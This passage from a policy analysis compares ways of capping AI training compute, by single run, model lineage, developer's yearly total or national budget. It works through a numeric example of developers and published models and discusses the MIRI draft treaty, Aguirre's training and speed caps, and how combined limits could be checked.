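**A merger of two open models.** Averaging two sets of weights takes almost no compute, so under a reset the merged model starts near zero. Under a transfer it inherits both histories, with shared ancestors counted once. If A and B both published their models and someone merged M2 with M3, the result would have 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 4.5 units by weight descent, which is legal. Counting the teacher as well would bring it to 8, which is over the cap, as would merging two unrelated models of 4 units each. Someone could merge models on an ordinary computer that no inspector watches, so the rule would have to apply when a company offers the merged model to users.

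MIRI's draft would probably cover a merger only if someone tried many mixtures and kept the best, since that is a search.

### How release affects each unit

Unless the rule adds up runs by different developers, publishing the weights hardly affects what a cap on single runs counts, because B's run takes 1 unit whoever made M1.

Publication is the central problem for a lineage cap. The cap is meant to count all the compute in a model's history, but once the weights are published, people outside the register can train the model further. If their count starts at zero, the cap misses the compute already used, and if they inherit the existing total, the cap depends on them to declare which model they started from.

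A developer cap is simple to apply, but a model's total compute can easily exceed it when developers build on each other's published weights. M1's pre-training, data generation and post-training took 3 units, all of which stay in A's account, so by publishing M1, A saves every other developer 3 units of its 5-unit allowance. Several companies could take turns publishing a base model while the others spent their whole allowance on improving it. Rules for joint ventures would miss this if they covered only unpublished weights.

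Adding M1's balance to B's annual total would close the gap, but B would have to record 2.5 or 6 units of compute that it never performed. The register would need to keep those units in a separate field, or a regulator adding up all developers' totals would count M1's compute once for every company that used the model.

Under a national budget, publishing a model's weights moves capability across borders without moving any compute. The compute for Composer 2's base is attributed to a Chinese developer, and the other three-quarters of the model's compute to an American one, though which state's budget that larger share counts against depends on the rule for rented chips. A state with few chips benefits most, since it can use its whole budget to improve models trained under other states' budgets.

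### The worked example

The table shows the ledgers of M2, which A trains, and M3, which B trains, under different rules for the compute behind M1. Figures are in units of 10²⁵ FLOP and exclude experiments. The limit is 5 except in the last row, which follows MIRI's draft and allows a tenth as much for training an old model.

| Rule | M2 (A) | M3 (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, weight descent only | 3.5, legal | 3.5, legal |
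| Transfer, weight and data descent | 7, illegal | 7, illegal |
| Reset for every developer | 1, legal | 1, legal |
| Open-resource exemption, A starts M2 within six months of release | 7, illegal | 1, legal |
| Open-resource exemption, A starts M2 later | 1, legal | 1, legal |
| M1 is older than the cap, limit 0.5 | 1, illegal | 1, illegal |

All these rows assume a freeze. If A also had to count B's work, the M1 family would total 4.5 by weight descent, leaving A half a unit, and 8 with the teacher included. M1 is already over the limit when the teacher counts, so under a transfer B may run the published model but may not train it.

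## Combining units and translating one limit into another

A treaty that limits a developer's whole year to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is much stricter than one that limits a single training run to the same figure, because the yearly limit also covers the experiments around the final runs, which usually take more compute than the runs do. Comparing the two treaties therefore requires an estimate of how much other compute a developer uses for each final run.

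### From a run limit to a yearly total

Let R be the limit on one run and f the share of a developer's research and development compute that its final runs take. A developer that trains one flagship model a year, right at the limit, then uses a yearly total of about

Y = R ÷ f.

Denain and Wu's figures for the final-run share f, based on three companies' spending, range from 9.6% to 22.6%, so the yearly total Y is roughly 4 to 10 times the run limit R. In the worked example, a run limit of 5 units of 10²⁵ FLOP converts to a yearly total of 22 to 52 units. Developer A used 12 units this year, 21% of them on final runs. At that share, a run limit of 5 converts to a yearly total of 24, so a cap of 5 on A's yearly total is almost five times as strict as a cap of 5 on its runs.

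The range is rough, partly because f measures dollars rather than operations. If a dollar buys half as many operations in experiments as in final runs, f rises to between 17.5% and 37%, and Y falls to between 2.7R and 5.7R. Denain and Wu also add together the final runs of every model a company released. At MiniMax, the Hailuo 02 model took about 40% of final-run spending, so the company's total spending was about 11 times that of its largest run, rather than the 4.4 times calculated from f.

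If a developer has several flagships and each needs its own experiments, the total grows in proportion to the number of flagships. If the same experiments serve all of them, each extra flagship adds only R.

| Flagships a year | Each needs its own experiments | All share the same experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4R to 10.4R | 4.4R to 10.4R |
| 2 | 8.8R to 20.8R | 5.4R to 11.4R |
| 4 | 17.7R to 41.7R | 7.4R to 13.4R |

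Growth in post-training has a similar effect if the limit applies to each run separately. If post-training uses p times as much compute as pre-training, a flagship pre-trained at the limit uses (1 + p)R in its final runs. If p is 0.1, which is the ratio of MIRI's two limits, the yearly total rises by at most a tenth. If p is 1, the total doubles if experiments grow in proportion, but rises only by R if experiments don't grow. If R covers both stages together, post-training can grow without changing the conversion.

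The share f also comes from companies that were not under a cap. A run limit caps the flagship but lets the rest of the developer's compute grow. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at about threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. If a developer at 10R tripled its compute and kept its flagship at R, its total would reach 30R within a year and f would fall from 10% to about 3%. A regulator who then recalculated the yearly limit from the new share would set it at 30R, enough to permit all of that growth. The conversion should therefore use a share measured before the cap took effect.

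The conversion also assumes that developers keep dividing their compute among runs as they usually do, but a yearly limit of 10R would permit a single run of 10R.

### What a small total proves

A total can't be smaller than any of its parts. If r is any run within a year, D the developer's total for that year, and N the total of the state that answers for the developer, then

r ≤ D ≤ N.

If D is no greater than R, no run by that developer exceeded R, and an inspector doesn't have to examine any of its jobs. If N is no greater than R, the same holds for every developer in the state. Developer C used 3 units this year, so all its runs were within a limit of 5. But a total can exceed R even when every run is within it, because there can be many runs. Developer A's largest run this year took 2 units, but its total was 12.

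*Governing Through the Cloud* applies this argument to cloud customers. An estimate of all the compute a customer used is an upper bound on the compute used by any one workload, even if the provider doesn't know what the customer was running. The provider therefore doesn't need to separate training from serving, which is one of the least reliable steps in calculating a development total.

The bound is strict only if the calculation uses the chips' peak speed. The paper estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 34% of peak speed. At full speed, about 20,000 would be enough. A provider that cleared every customer with fewer than 60,000 chips would be relying on typical behaviour, so it could not be certain that they had all stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

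The MIRI draft uses a bound of this kind for small clusters. Sixteen H100s running flat out in 8-bit arithmetic for a year perform

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is exactly the draft's limit for one training run. Scher and colleagues explain that limiting the speed of unmonitored hardware makes an illegally large run on it infeasibly slow. By the same calculation, a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would clear any developer that has no more than about 800 H100s for the year.

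There are three ways for a run to escape the bound:

- It can cross from one period into the next, unless the total covers any twelve consecutive months and the run is shorter than that.
- It can use several providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a next-generation run takes about ten times the compute of its predecessor, so keeping each provider's share below a threshold near today's frontier would require more than ten providers. That works against runs far above a limit. A run of 8 units under a limit of 5 needs only two providers, so someone has to combine their figures.
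- It can start from another developer's weights, as B's training of M3 does. A developer's total limits the size of its runs but not the lineages of its models.

The bound is not useful for the largest developers. At peak speed, the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would pass 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about four hours. Epoch AI notes that even one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous GPT-4-sized training runs.

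National totals give an even looser bound. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers together probably used less than half. Most of the compute in a worldwide count therefore belongs to companies that are not training frontier models. A total for the United States could not show that any developer had complied, though a state with only 800 H100s would need no further inspection.

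### Pairs of limits

Combining two limits is useful only if the wider unit has the higher limit. Every run that contributes to a model is part of that model's lineage, so if both limits are 5 units, the run limit prohibits almost nothing beyond what the lineage limit already does. The worked example therefore assumes limits of 3 units for a run, 5 for a lineage with weight and data descent, 10 for a developer's year and 12 for a state's year.

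| Case | Largest run (3) | Lineage (5) | Developer's year (10) | State's year (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A makes M1 this year | 2, legal | 6, illegal | 12, illegal | 15, illegal |
| C trains this year | At most 3, legal | At most 3, legal | 3, legal | 15, illegal |
| A trains M2 next year | 1, legal | 7, illegal | 1, legal | 1, legal |
| B trains M3 next year | 1, legal | 7, illegal | 1, legal | 1, legal |

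**Run and lineage.** Under a run limit alone, a developer can keep training the same weights in one permitted run after another. A lineage limit caps the total across those runs. The run limit still works when a developer leaves an ancestor out of the register. Even if A omitted T from M1's entry, A could not add more than 3 units in any one run, and an inspector can check each run's size from machine records before and during training.

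**Lineage and developer total.** If a lineage limit leaves out experiments, a developer could pass off an undeclared run as an experiment. A developer total counts the compute either way. The lineage limit, in turn, covers models that developers build on other people's work, such as M3, and models that they train over several years.

An auditor can also check the two records against each other. This year's entries for M0 and M1 add up to 3 units of new compute, and the declared experiments add up to 8, for a total of 11. If the chip records show 12, the auditor can ask about the missing unit, which the abandoned run used.

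**Run and national budget.** A national budget of 12 units allows a state to spend everything on one model, which would take about 28 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half speed. Adding a limit of 3 units per run would force the state to divide that compute into at least four runs. The budget limits the total compute that companies can use across many permitted runs, and it doesn't grow when new companies enter.

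Under this pair of limits, the four runs could still all train the same weights and produce a 12-unit model, so the run limit needs an aggregation clause. The state could also do four separate runs at once, which only a limit on speed would prevent.

### Aguirre's two caps and the MIRI draft

Aguirre combines a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training with a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. The training cap also counts the compute used to train a model's ancestors, so a single number limits both the whole lineage and each run in it. Like most lineage rules, this cap leaves experiments largely uncounted.

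The speed cap limits the compute an AI system uses to produce its next output, divided by the time between outputs, as Aguirre defines it. None of the four units measures this. The cap equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s, all working for one system. It addresses a gap in every training cap, since a developer can make up for less training by spending more compute on each answer. But the limit is high and applies to each system. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have run about 17 systems at the cap, if the rule treated them as separate.

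The caps on total compute and speed also interact. Aguirre's provision limits the total compute "going into any AI model output", which covers both training the model and producing the output. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP has 10²⁶ left under the 10²⁷ cap, which it would use up in about 12 days at the maximum speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A significant human contribution to the input would restart the count. Read literally, the rule limits how long a heavily trained model can work at full speed without human involvement.

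Aguirre does not cap the yearly compute of a developer or a state. But his plan would provide much of the data needed for such a cap, because whoever controls the hardware would have to report all the computation done on it. Clusters capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would also need regular permission to keep running.

The MIRI draft has no lineage cap, though its lower limit for post-training partly serves the same purpose, and it restricts research instead of counting experiments. It most closely resembles a run limit paired with a national budget, but it has a register of each state's chips instead of the budget.

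*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals, four of which leave the numbers open. The other four limit training compute, and only Aguirre's and one by Miotti add a strict limit on speed. Miotti's allows 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in his 2023 treaty, but only 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If the speed limit applied to training, a run would take more than three years to reach the compute limit, so in practice the speed limit would determine how large models could get. The comparison has no category for a developer's or a state's yearly total.

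### What combining limits costs

Each added unit needs its own records, and some are much harder to get than others. Regulators can check a developer or national total largely from cloud providers' existing billing and usage records. A lineage limit needs evidence about training data, which, according to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers by design usually can't inspect. A run limit with a national budget is therefore probably the easiest pair to check, and a lineage limit with a developer total the hardest.

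Combined limits also expose more commercial secrets. A lineage entry lists the teacher models and data sources behind a product, and a developer total reveals to competitors how much a company spends on research. Pooling records from several cloud providers could raise antitrust problems. Confidential computing is one possible remedy. It uses a sealed part of the chip to let a customer prove a fact about a job without showing the code or data. Chips such as the H100 have the necessary hardware, but when *Governing Through the Cloud* appeared, nobody had fully validated the method in commercial use, and researchers had done little work on proving how much compute a training job used.

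Disputes over which limit applies would be common. Under the four limits in the table, the largest run a developer may start is the smallest of

If a run is capped at 3 units of compute, a model's lineage at 5, a developer at 10 and a state's year at 12, the largest run a developer can start is the smallest of four numbers: 3, 5 minus the compute already counted in the lineage of the model it starts from, 10 minus the developer's total so far, and 12 minus the state's total so far that year.

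The ledger here must also include any teacher model the run will use. If there were no lineage limit and A and C worked at a steady pace this year, state X would reach its limit of 12 units around 19 October. A would have used 9.6 units and C 2.4, so both would have to stop while still within their own limits. Setting shares in advance would prevent that, but the shares would then be the limits that matter.

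A regulator can reduce the burden by checking the broadest total first and asking for details only when that total exceeds the run limit. State Y's total next year is 1 unit, so nobody would need to check its training jobs for oversized runs. C's total this year is 3, so its runs wouldn't need checking either. Of the three developers, only A would have to produce records of individual runs. This method doesn't work for a lineage limit, so B would still have to declare that M3 started from M1.
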